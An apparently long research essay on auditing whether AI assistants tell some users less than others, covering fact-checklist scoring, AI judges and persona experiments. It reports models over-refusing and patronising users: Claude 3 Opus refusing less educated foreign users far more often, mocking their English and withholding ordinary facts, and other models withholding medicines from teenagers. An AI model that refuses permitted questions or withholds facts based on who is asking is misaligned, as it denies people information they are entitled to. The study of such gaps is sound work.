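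Some services reserve detail for verified professionals. A hospital might let its assistant give sedative doses to clinicians but not to the public. The doses could also help a relative caring for someone at home, and the relative hasn't declined them, so only safety can justify the restriction. The hospital has to apply it consistently, based on verified licences. If typing "I'm a nurse" is enough to get the doses, the restriction mainly benefits people confident enough to say so. It should also cover only the dangerous detail, since everyone needs to know the warning signs of an overdose. If the leaflet in the box already lists the doses, withholding them protects nobody. The assistant should always tell the relative that it is withholding something, so that they can ask a pharmacist.

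The simplest case is a user who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with paracetamol and wants just a yes or no. They should get a short answer, but it should include any warning that would reverse it, so "Yes for most adults, but not if you've had a stomach ulcer" respects the request better than a bare "Yes". The request also applies only to the question it came with. If the assistant saves "prefers short answers" to memory and applies it three months later to a question about chest pain, it is guessing that the user wants a short answer to that question too.

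### When people get less because they ask less

Under the test, a user's request for less information justifies giving less. Many people never make that request but ask fewer questions. In the lung cancer consultations that Gordon and colleagues recorded, the racial gap in information disappeared after they adjusted for how actively patients participated. If users of AI assistants show the same pattern, one can argue that the assistant treats everyone alike and that quieter users have chosen shorter answers.

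The best-known evidence for taking that choice seriously comes from a 2002 national survey of 2,765 American adults. Nearly all (96%) wanted to be offered choices and asked for their opinions, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to their doctor. Some of the same people were among the 44% who preferred to rely on doctors for medical knowledge instead of looking for it themselves. People with more education were more likely to want an active role, and Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to want doctors to decide. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, which defends a patient's right to hand decisions over, cites a similar result from just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, 69% of whom agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor.

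On this view, an auditor who insists on equal information would override what people want. *Population Health Could Do Far More to Mitigate Health Disparities* gives a medical example. Surgeons implant defibrillators less often in Black patients than in white patients who have comparable medical reasons for the implant. If Black patients decline the operation more often after proper counselling, requiring equal implantation rates would go against their wishes.

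The same example shows the problem with applying the argument to information. The other possible explanation is that Black patients receive less counselling, which the article calls an inequity. Patients can decline an operation because they know about it, but they can't decline a fact in the same way if no one has told them it exists.

*Importance of clarifying patients' desired role in shared decision making* (Politi, Dizon and colleagues, 2013) replies to the common reading of the survey by separating deliberation (considering the options and what matters to the patient) from determination (making the choice). The 52% were giving up determination but still wanted to take part in deliberation, which is the part that requires information. The paper also cites a study on invasive procedures in which 93% of patients wanted their doctors to tell them the risks. The same split appeared in *Kusankha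 Pamodzi*, a survey of 50 cancer patients in Malawi, where 24% wanted the medical team to make the decisions but 94% definitely wanted to know how likely treatment was to cure them or whether their life was at risk.

The finding that 44% relied on their doctor for knowledge is also stronger evidence for this reply than against it. People who don't plan to look things up have fewer other sources, so an omission by the doctor harms them more.

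A defender of the gap can answer that agreeing to "more information" in a survey takes no effort, and that behaviour is better evidence of what people want. This argument is weak with doctors. Politi and colleagues report that some patients keep quiet because they fear a doctor will label them "difficult" and give them worse care, and that many do not know their preferences matter to the decision. The argument is stronger with assistants, because a user can ask ten follow-up questions without annoying anyone, so stopping after one is somewhat better evidence that they had enough information. But someone who has never heard of a drug interaction still can't ask about it.

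The defender's best reply to the Institute of Medicine's footnote is that if only fully informed preferences count, nobody can ever decline information, because they would first have to receive it. Such a rule would be disrespectful in its own way, and it would make a user who wants only a yes or no read the whole leaflet. The solution is to require much less than full understanding. An assistant can give the few facts that matter most, say what kind of further information exists, and let the user ignore it. For example, it can say "There are also some less common side effects, if you want them," so that the user knows what they would be declining without having to read it. Politi and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors explain that options exist before asking how involved the patient wants to be.

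Surveys of patients also suggest that doctors tend to involve them too little. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that on average about 60% of patients had the role they wanted, and that the others generally wanted to take part more than they had. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients want more info for shared decision making* reports that 90% of 1,068 American adults wanted their doctors to offer them options and that far fewer received them. All of this evidence is about doctors, and most of it is about decisions more than facts. Asking users of AI assistants the same questions could give different results, particularly for trivial matters, which people may not care about.

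Even a free choice to ask fewer questions may have unequal causes. Julian Le Grand argued in *Equity, health, and health care* (1987) that the usual conceptions of equity ignore how differences in health arise. *Unequal Treatment* lists assertiveness in seeking care among the aspects of social position that affect the care people get. Under counterfactual fairness, a habit of asking few questions would not justify a gap if the protected attribute caused the habit, because the same person with a different attribute would have asked more and learned more.

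So fewer questions can justify less detail, but not leaving out the core facts. The assistant has to volunteer important facts to people who don't prompt it, which equal treatment in the narrow sense would not require. Group averages also can't replace asking each person what they want. Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to prefer that doctors decide, but Politi and colleagues conclude from the wider evidence that age, education and health literacy do not consistently predict how involved a person wants to be. They add that doctors who guess are often wrong.

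### Equal content or personal answers

An auditor could avoid most of these judgements by requiring the same content for everyone. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defends this rule for factual questions, arguing that an assistant may adapt the phrasing or complexity of its answer but that the facts should not depend on who is asking. Yousefi and colleagues summarise the rule as "Vary the wrapping, not the contents." The rule is easy to check, and it removes the temptation to guess what somebody can understand.

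Requiring identical content works best when a question has one short answer. For example, the university where a scientist studied is the same whether a professor or a schoolchild asks. Akpinar and colleagues used two classifiers to filter out questions that might be subjective, which removed 1.4% of the general-knowledge questions in their test sets but 19.1% of the biomedical ones. Advice is harder still, because much of the skill lies in choosing what to mention. A 68-year-old who takes heart medication and a healthy 21-year-old should not get identical advice on cold remedies. Giving them the same content would violate vertical equity and could make each answer longer and less relevant.

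The same content can also inform people unequally. If a hospital leaflet uses terms that half its readers don't know, that half can't use the facts it contains. How informative a text is depends partly on whether the reader can use it, so someone who needs a term explained may need more text to end up equally well informed.

Yousefi and colleagues therefore propose a factual floor, a set of core facts that every user should get when they are relevant. Above the floor, the assistant can adapt its answers freely. The floor applies only where the medical guidance is the same for the users concerned, so it has to allow for age, as it does for pregnancy. This is a better rule than identical content because it leaves room for extra facts that only some people need. However, an assistant could meet the floor for everyone while giving one group the bare minimum and another group everything useful,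 so the auditor still has to apply the ordered test to whatever lies above the floor.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Auditors can also check answers against developers' own written norms. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which the company has revised several times since 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on the February 2025 version, describes models that work to understand users' goals, clarify assumptions and leave decisions to the user. This favours personalising answers by asking users instead of guessing. The same version strengthened the wording on fairness. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, it replaced encouraging fairness with upholding it, which bears more directly on how the model itself treats people.

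The clearest rule about treating one group differently concerns age. On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT* reports that they place teenagers' safety above all other goals. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* lists four: put safety ahead of competing values, encourage real-world support, talk to teenagers like teenagers, and be open about what the assistant is. A rule that applies to everyone in an age band meets the consistency requirement, at least when the company has the user's age right. None of the four principles requires a model to withhold the name of a medicine. But a model that applies the principles on safety and real-world support clumsily could easily refer a teenager to a trusted adult and leave out the facts, so auditors should check that it provides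 both the referral and the facts.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gave fairness as a reason for publishing such rules. People need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can identify and question unfair treatment. That is a sound aim, but a published rule helps users only if they can tell when the model has departed from it, and they can seldom tell when it has left something out.

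*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask for help that treats people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", and reject help given in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They say helpfulness should also reflect care for a user's deeper interests and intentions, which allows Claude to add a warning that the user did not request. The ideal of the intelligent adult doesn't cover most of the hard cases about minors. Anthropic doesn't allow people under 18 to use Claude, though some presumably do.

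Askell and Carlsmith warn that a rigid rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. That argument applies well to routine referrals, which can take the place of an answer. But they also accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules, which is a serious problem for an auditor. An auditor can point to an answer that broke a rule, but when the model uses judgement, every omission may have a plausible excuse, and the auditor has to compare many answers to find out whether the excuses favour the same people each time.

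## Scoring how much an answer tells the user

An auditor who compares hundreds of answers needs a score for each one. Researchers use several scores that a computer can calculate with little computation, but most of these can stay the same when an answer loses an important fact.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Very short answers | Whether the words contain any facts |
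| Multiple-choice accuracy | Wrong facts | Facts the assistant could give but doesn't volunteer |
| Refusal rate | Answers that decline to help | Vague or incomplete answers |
| Similarity to a reference text | Answers far from a model answer | One missing or reversed fact |
| Reading level | Long words and sentences | The content |
| Fact recall | Missing or wrong facts on a checklist | Facts not on the list, and whether the reader understood |
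| Entropy measure | Vague claims | Whether a claim is relevant or true |

### Where the simple measures fail

Word count is the easiest of these measures to calculate and the least useful. For *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about women's health, four to six clinicians answered each question independently. Their answers averaged 94 words, while AI models typically write 200 to 500, so a ranking by length would put the clinicians last.

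Multiple-choice accuracy is a better test of knowledge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told three models who the user was and then gave them exam questions with ten options each. This method can show whether a model gives some users more wrong answers. But a model that always picks a dangerous drug interaction out of a list might still never mention it to a user who asks about a new medicine, because the user doesn't supply a list that includes the right answer.

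A refusal rate counts a vague answer as a success, and whether a refusal is good or bad depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues count refusals of harmful requests as a sign of safety. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) gives an example of the opposite, in which a model that knew the user was Muslim responded to a school arithmetic problem about reselling a house by warning that the question promoted illegal activities.

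Other measures compare an answer with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and BERTScore compares the words' meanings as a language model represents them. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both to compare ways of personalising text. When a small model wrote abstracts, the BERTScores of very different methods mostly fell between 0.84 and 0.87, and the study added AI judging to assess what the overlap measures miss. Word overlap also treats "Take this with ibuprofen" and "Never take this with ibuprofen" as nearly identical. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, points out that doctors can respond to the same patient in several acceptable ways, so a good answer can look nothing like the reference.

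Reading level can stay the same while technical content disappears, as it did in the physics answers that Upadhyay and colleagues tested.

Fact-checking programs split an answer into separate claims and calculate the share that is true, which researchers call precision. This score can stay almost the same when an answer loses its most important information. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this by having a model answer 6,733 questions and then delete the most important piece of information from each answer. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answer described his resistance to the US and Mexican armies but omitted that he was Apache. On questions with a single answer, precision went from 82.6% to 82.8%. The share of vital facts that the answers contained fell from 52% to 27%.

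An auditor looking for omissions therefore has to start from what the answer should contain. Omissions are also a larger problem than errors in at least one widely used product. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used checklists written by physicians to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its health search results. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and errors for the other 11%.

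### Measuring how much a claim narrows the possibilities

A vague claim is harder to score than a missing one, because it does tell the user something. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much. They were studying a method that makes a model less specific when it is unsure, and they needed to know how much information survived. Their measure is:

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| ÷ log|E|

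Here *c* is a claim about something, *E* is the set of all things of that type, and *E_c* contains the members of *E* for which the claim would be true. If every member of a set is equally likely, the logarithm of the set's size is its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. *I(c)* is therefore the share of the original uncertainty that the claim removes.

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The claim that Alan Turing was born in London therefore scores 1 − log(20,313) ÷ log(12,352,844), or about 0.39. The vaguer claim that he was born in England fits 135,340 people and scores about 0.28, so it keeps about 70% of the information. The claim that he was a person fits everyone and scores 0.

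An answer's score is the sum of the scores of its distinct claims, so repeating a claim adds nothing. The score doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, which Goren and colleagues check separately, or on whether the user needed them. Turing's exact date of birth would score higher than his profession, even if the user had asked what he did for a living. The measure also treats everyone in Wikidata as equally likely to come up in conversation, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. They say medical answers would need a separate measure.

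The formula is therefore a poor overall score for advice, but an auditor can use it to decide how to word a checklist. The item "names at least one standard medicine" rules out many more answers than "mentions medication", which almost any answer would satisfy, including the vague reply about postpartum depression.

### Writing the fact checklist

A fact checklist is a list, fixed before testing, of the facts that a good answer to a question should contain. Fact recall is the share of that list that an answer states correctly, weighted by importance if the auditor wishes:

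fact recall = total weight of the facts stated correctly ÷ total weight of all the facts on the list

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced the method in 2003, in its tests of question-answering systems. Its assessors called the facts "nuggets", and each had to be something they could mark as present or absent.

People who know the subject should write the list, but a language model can help. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list from relevant documents. Editing an AI draft of 30 facts took them about an hour, which suggests that they weren't simply approving it, though a draft may still influence its editors. An auditor should also draft the list from guidelines or leaflets instead of the assistant's answers, because a list drawn from those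 answers would miss any fact the assistant always leaves out.

Several experts should then review the draft independently. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical research, physicians mark each item "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure" and settle their differences in writing before the list is frozen. The procedure also includes scoring an empty answer, which takes almost no effort and must show every item as not met. An item such as "does not recommend antibiotics" would fail this check, because an empty answer satisfies it. The physicians who reviewed the *MedRealMM* lists removed or revised items that fitted only the original doctor's reply.

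The reviewers also decide how much each fact counts. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), a report on a later round of the NIST tests, gives a weight of 1 to "vital" facts, which a good answer must contain, and 0.5 to "okay" facts, which are worth having. People should decide which facts are vital, since AI labelled more facts vital in that round than the human assessors did. Nobody has a principled way to choose the exact weights, which Wanner and colleagues leave as an open question. The practical solution is to try more than one set of weights and check whether the gap remains.

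### A worked example

Suppose a teacher and a cleaner ask an assistant what they should know before starting warfarin, a blood thinner. Their prompts differ only in the stated job. The auditor's checklist has four essential facts worth 2 points each and six useful facts worth 1 point each, for a total of 14 points.

| Fact | Weight | Teacher's answer | Cleaner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin makes bleeding more likely | 2 | Yes | Yes |
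| Which signs of bleeding are urgent | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Regular blood tests are necessary | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Common painkillers such as ibuprofen can be dangerous with it | 2 | Yes | No |
| Take it at the same time each day | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the amount of leafy greens steady | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| What to do about a missed dose | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Limit alcohol | 1 | Yes | No |
| Tell dentists and surgeons | 1 | Yes | No |
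| Carry an alert card | 1 | No | No |

The teacher's answer states four essential and five useful facts, so its fact recall is (4 × 2 + 5) ÷ 14 = 13/14, or 0.93. The cleaner's answer states three of each and scores (3 × 2 + 3) ÷ 14 = 9/14, or 0.64, a gap of 0.29. If the teacher's answer has 212 words and the cleaner's has 205, with reassurance in place of the missing facts, a word count would show almost no difference. The cleaner's answer also contains no errors and no refusal, so checking for those would not reveal the gap either.

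The weights make little difference here. If every fact counts equally, the scores are 0.90 and 0.60 and the gap is 0.30. If only the essential facts count, the scores are 1 and 0.75 and the gap is 0.25. One pair of answers doesn't establish an informativeness gap, so the auditor has to average over many questions and repetitions.

### Scoring vague and wrong statements

Suppose the cleaner's answer had said that "some medicines don't mix with warfarin". That is true, but it wouldn't stop anyone from buying ibuprofen. One version of the score in the 2024 NIST report gives half credit for a partly stated fact, and a stricter version gives none.

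The choice of whether to give credit for partly stated facts matters more when an AI judge does the marking. On the lists that people had edited, the AI judge in Pradeep and colleagues' study marked 19% of the facts as partly stated, compared with 7% for human assessors. With no credit for partial statements, average recall is about 27% using the AI's labels and about 36% using the human labels. With half credit, the averages are 37% and 39%. Half credit therefore hides much of the disagreement between the AI judge and the human assessors, while strict scoring makes that disagreement look like missing information. An auditor should calculate recall both ways and be suspicious of a gap between users that appears under only one method.

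In fact recall, a wrong statement and an omission both get no credit, although the wrong statement can do more harm. Many medical checklists therefore deduct points for statements the answer should avoid. HealthBench, the set of 5,000 health conversations from which Agnoli and colleagues took their questions, deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. Checking for specific errors also finds more of them. In the researchers' general test for factual errors, 93% of the summaries passed. But where physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to look for, 22% of the summaries contained at least one.

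It is better to report these errors separately than to subtract them from fact recall. An answer that earns 9 points and loses 3 for a dangerous error gets the same total as a safe answer that earns 6. The first user received a dangerous error and the second received fewer facts, and a developer would need to fix these problems differently.

### Checking an AI judge against people

Marking 1,000 answers against ten facts each requires 10,000 decisions, so auditors usually give most of the work to a language model. To check the model's marks, they have people mark a sample of the same answers. *LiveMedBench* (2026) had two physicians and the AI judge mark the same 50 cases, then compared the judge's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other. This is a fair standard because the judge can't match both physicians when they disagree.

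Cohen's kappa works here as it does for consultations, but medical benchmarks mostly use macro-F1. The F1 score for "stated" combines the share of the judge's "stated" labels that are correct with the share of the facts actually stated that the judge found. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 score for "not stated". *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that both labels then count equally, so always choosing the more common label does little to raise a judge's score.

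AI judges do about as well as physicians by this measure. Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians' labels, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another's. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical language models, reports 0.698 for a different judge and 0.672 for physicians. Changing judges partway through an audit is still unsafe. When the *MeditronFO* team regraded another model's answers, the new judge was 6.4 points stricter than GPT-4.1 on one group of criteria. The difference varied by type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it.

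Even a judge that treats everyone alike can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose it recognises 90% of the facts that an answer states (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 70% of those that the answer doesn't state (its specificity). The teacher's answer states nine of the ten facts, so the judge would credit it on average with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The cleaner's answer states six and would get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The unweighted gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical screening:

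true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the teacher, this gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 0.90, which is correct. The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the human-marked sample. In an example with these error rates, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-marked cases to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1.

The correction can backfire if the judge is more accurate for one group than for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined how well two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for random guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Applying one shared correction to both models could even produce a confident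 finding that the worse model was better. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of users. An auditor therefore needs a human-marked sample for each group, which in Lee and colleagues' example would mean about 400 cases for two groups.

AI judges are also more reliable on averages than on individual questions. Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 sets of answers twice, once with fully automatic scoring and once with people editing the checklists and marking the answers against them. The two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical order), but the average correlation on individual questions was only 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when the AI judge used the human-edited checklists. This suggests people should spend their time on the checklists first, and should personally mark any individual answer that an audit report highlights.

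### Summarising scores across groups

With two groups, the auditor can report the difference between their average scores or the ratio of the lower to the higher. The ratio shows how large the difference is relative to the scores themselves. Averages of 0.40 and 0.10 differ by as much as 0.90 and 0.60, but in the first case the worse-served group gets only a quarter of the information the other group gets. With more groups, the auditor can compare the highest and lowest averages or report only the lowest, called the worst-group score.

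Zhang and colleagues summarise 18 identities with a measure called personalization bias:

PB = (1 ÷ |I|) × Σ|s_i − s̄|

Here *I* is the set of identities, *s_i* is the average score for identity *i*, and *s̄* is the mean across identities. The formula gives the average distance from that mean. Vijjini and colleagues, who introduced the term, had used the square root of the average squared distance, which gives more weight to identities whose scores are far from the mean.

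These summaries can disagree about which of three invented assistants is fairest:

| | Average fact recall in four groups | Difference | Ratio | Worst group | Personalization bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Assistant Y | 0.80, 0.80, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Assistant Z | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

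Y does better than X on the difference and the ratio, while X does better on the worst-group score and personalization bias. Under the older formula for personalization bias, Y does better instead, with 0.12 to X's 0.13. Assistant Z tells every group less than X or Y does but looks perfect on every summary except the worst-group score, so an auditor who relied on the other summaries would reward levelling down.

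Personalization bias also becomes less sensitive to a single low-scoring group as the number of groups grows. If 17 groups average 0.90 and one averages 0.60, the personalization bias is only 0.03. The measure doesn't show which group gets less, and because it can't be negative, chance variation alone will make it greater than zero. It is useful for comparing many models quickly, but an audit should publish every group's score, along with the worst group's score and the difference between the worst and best.

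### How fact recall can mislead

Padding can't raise fact recall directly, because repeated or irrelevant sentences match nothing on the list. But an assistant that writes down everything it can will match more items than one that selects what matters. In the 2024 NIST tests, longer answers generally contained more vital facts, though answers of the same length also varied widely. Some developers subtract points for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, uses this adjustment:

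adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The constant *c* is 0.0000784 on the benchmark's hardest questions, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by nearly 8 points out of 100. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. KMed-31B scored 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41 after the adjustment, and working backwards gives unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39. A penalty this strong could create a false gap in an audit, because plain wording often takes more space. Auditors should report length and fact recall separately.

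A checklist can also work for only one kind of user. The warfarin list would suit most older patients, but it leaves out that warfarin can harm an unborn baby, which anyone who might become pregnant needs to know. *ClinConsensus* has a category for answers that don't fit local guidelines, regulations or access to care, since good advice in one country can be useless in another. The auditor can keep a core list for everyone and add items that apply only under stated conditions, such as pregnancy or living in a particular country. These conditions have to be based on what users need. If the list for cleaners is shorter because its writers expected cleaners to want less information, the assistant can score perfectly while telling them less.

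The judge may also recognise facts more easily in formal prose. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) lists several biases that researchers have found in AI judges, including leniency and a preference for their own output. A preference for formal prose isn't on the list, but it would be particularly harmful here, because assistants often write more plainly for some users. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the facts in formal answers and 75% of those in plain ones, and wrongly credits 10% of missing facts in both. If a formal answer and a plain answer each state six of ten facts, they would score 0.58 and 0.49 on average. The auditor can check for this bias by rewriting a sample of answers in both styles, having a person confirm that the facts are unchanged, and comparing the judge's scores.

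Finally, an answer can state a fact that the reader doesn't understand. "Your INR requires periodic monitoring" would satisfy the item about blood tests, but many patients don't know that INR measures how slowly their blood clots. Neither fact recall nor reading level measures whether they understood. To find out, the auditor has to show answers to people from each group and ask them to explain in their own words what they would do. Clinicians use this method, called teach-back, with patients. Scoring the explanations against the same checklist shows how much of the information people understood. Testing every answer this way would take too long, so it makes sense to start with the facts that are most dangerous to misunderstand.

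## Testing what changes when users say who they are

Once an auditor can score answers, the simplest way to look for a gap is to ask the same questions with and without a biography of the user. The biography can be a sentence in the user's message, a longer profile, or a line that looks like one of the assistant's stored memories.

Auditors need to compare biographies with one another as well as with no biography, because adding any biography may change an answer. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, using questions whose right answers did not depend on the user. Without a biography, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 91% of the questions right. It got 80% right when its memory described a wealthy, well-connected user, and 77% when its memory described someone facing economic or social barriers. An auditor who compared only the disadvantaged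 user with no biography would report a penalty of almost 14 points, although the wealthy user's biography also lowered the score by nearly 11 points, and the gap between the two users was under 3 points.

### Choices in designing the test

Changing one trait at a time shows which trait matters but misses any penalty that appears only when traits combine. Testing combinations can find those penalties, but it requires many more comparisons. Fang and colleagues needed 81 profiles to cover every combination of four characteristics with three categories each. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of the explanations that four models chose and wrote for Indian and American students, made 928 comparisons. Even if the students' traits had no effect, about 46 of these would have passed the usual 5% significance test by chance. After the audit corrected for this, 209 differences remained significant.

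Auditors can use invented or real biographies. With an invented biography, they can change one detail and keep the rest, but they may write a stereotype. Real people describe themselves more naturally, but two real biographies differ in many ways at once. A sensible compromise is to edit only the tested detail in a real biography. The questions can also come from real users. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) takes questions from an online support forum for people with eating disorders and pairs them with template biographies that vary the user's body size, gender, race and vulnerability to eating disorders.

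Multiple-choice questions let an auditor mark thousands of answers with little effort. Open questions are closer to what people ask and can reveal omissions, but each one needs its own fact checklist.

In an experiment cited by Weeber and colleagues, Neumann and colleagues found more bias when the biography was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt is the background text that a company's software puts before a conversation. An auditor who wants to know how a particular product behaves should put the information where that product puts it.

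### Education, English and country of origin

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), an MIT study, found more wrong answers and refusals for users with less schooling and weaker English. The researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a user biography. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model chose none of the options.

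Most of the biographies were invented. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing and fixing old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, has similar hobbies and writes in broken English. Their educated counterparts are a Harvard-trained neuroscientist and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is also imperfect. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused, averaged over both question sets.

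| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, three times its rate for users with no biography. It refused less educated Americans and more educated foreigners about as often as users with no biography, so an audit that varied one trait at a time would have missed the problem. The other two models showed no such rise.

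The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users and for the other models. In one reply to a question about investing, Claude imitated the user's broken English and wrote as if it lived in the user's village. Claude also declined to tell less educated users from Iran or Russia about topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks, although it answered the same questions correctly for others. When one of these users asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with his interests in fishing and cars.

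Jimmy and Alexei differ from the two scientists in much more than schooling, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a second experiment with more closely matched biographies. Each pair described users from the same country with the same hobbies, in very similar language, and changed only the level of education. On SciQ, less education lowered Claude's score from 94.1% to 91.7% for the American user and from 94.8% to 69.3% for the Iranian user. These scores count refusals as incorrect, so the drop may include both refusals and mistakes. But the experiment is good evidence that being Iranian and having less education compounded each other in this model, since the more educated Iranian user scored no lower than the more educated American.

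The other models behaved differently with the same matched biographies. GPT-4's SciQ scores stayed within a point of its score without a biography, although they fell by two to three points in another experiment with less educated users from three countries. Llama 3's score fell for everyone, including the educated American, from 89% to 67%. Having any biography in the prompt seems to have been the main problem for Llama.

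To compare educated users from the United States, Iran and China, the researchers adapted real biographies of doctoral students. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed almost no differences between countries. Claude did worse for Iranian users, scoring about 92% on SciQ compared with 95% for Americans, but on TruthfulQA it did better for Chinese users than for a user with no biography. The largest gaps in the study came from invented biographies, possibly because these are exaggerated or because the real ones described only educated people. The researchers could not find suitable real biographies of people with little schooling.

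Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study at the AAAI conference in March 2026, but the three models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have replaced them several times since. The 11% refusal rate is therefore not an estimate for current assistants. Rerunning the same biographies on current models would be cheap and would show whether the problem remains. The newer studies described below can't show this because they use other biographies and questions.

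### Age and expertise in advice on quitting smoking

The smoking audit by Yousefi and colleagues tested newer models and used open questions. Its twelve invented users were 16, 21, 40 or 68, with three levels of self-described knowledge at each age. The novices mostly described their smoking. The experts were a teenage volunteer at a stop-smoking clinic, a pre-med student, the lung specialist who smokes in secret, and a retired pharmacist. Each model gave 240 answers before the researchers added any instruction about core facts.

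The table shows how often each model named a prescription medicine to users of each age, and how many more or fewer of the seven kinds of fact it gave to experts than to novices.

| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 | Age 68 | Experts' facts compared with novices' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 70% | 78% | 88% | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 98% | 97% | 97% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 78% | 90% | 85% | −0.5 |
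| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 37% | 65% | 75% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 83% | 88% | 88% | +0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 100% | 98% | 100% | −0.5 |

Every model named prescription medicines least often to teenagers. The effect on total facts was much smaller. GPT-5.5 gave teenagers 4.40 facts and 40-year-olds 5.08, and the missing medicines account for nearly all of that difference. Claude Sonnet was about half as likely to name a medicine to teenagers as to anyone else, but its totals differed by only 0.3 of a fact between ages, so it must have given teenagers more of the other facts. An auditor who compared only the totals would have missed how large the gap in medicines was, so it is worth comparing groups on each important fact as well.

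The gap for experts was more general, and five of the six models, all but GPT-5.5, gave them fewer facts. Claude Sonnet gave novices 4.17 facts and experts 2.74, and experts were less likely to hear about prescription medicines, health risks and telephone quit-lines. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a claim of expertise as a sign that the user already knows the basics. They doubt that experts got the same content in fewer words, because the two Claude models wrote answers of similar length for everyone. But the experts may have received information that the seven categories don't cover. For example, an answer that explains how to combine a patch with nicotine gum scores no higher than one that just mentions patches.

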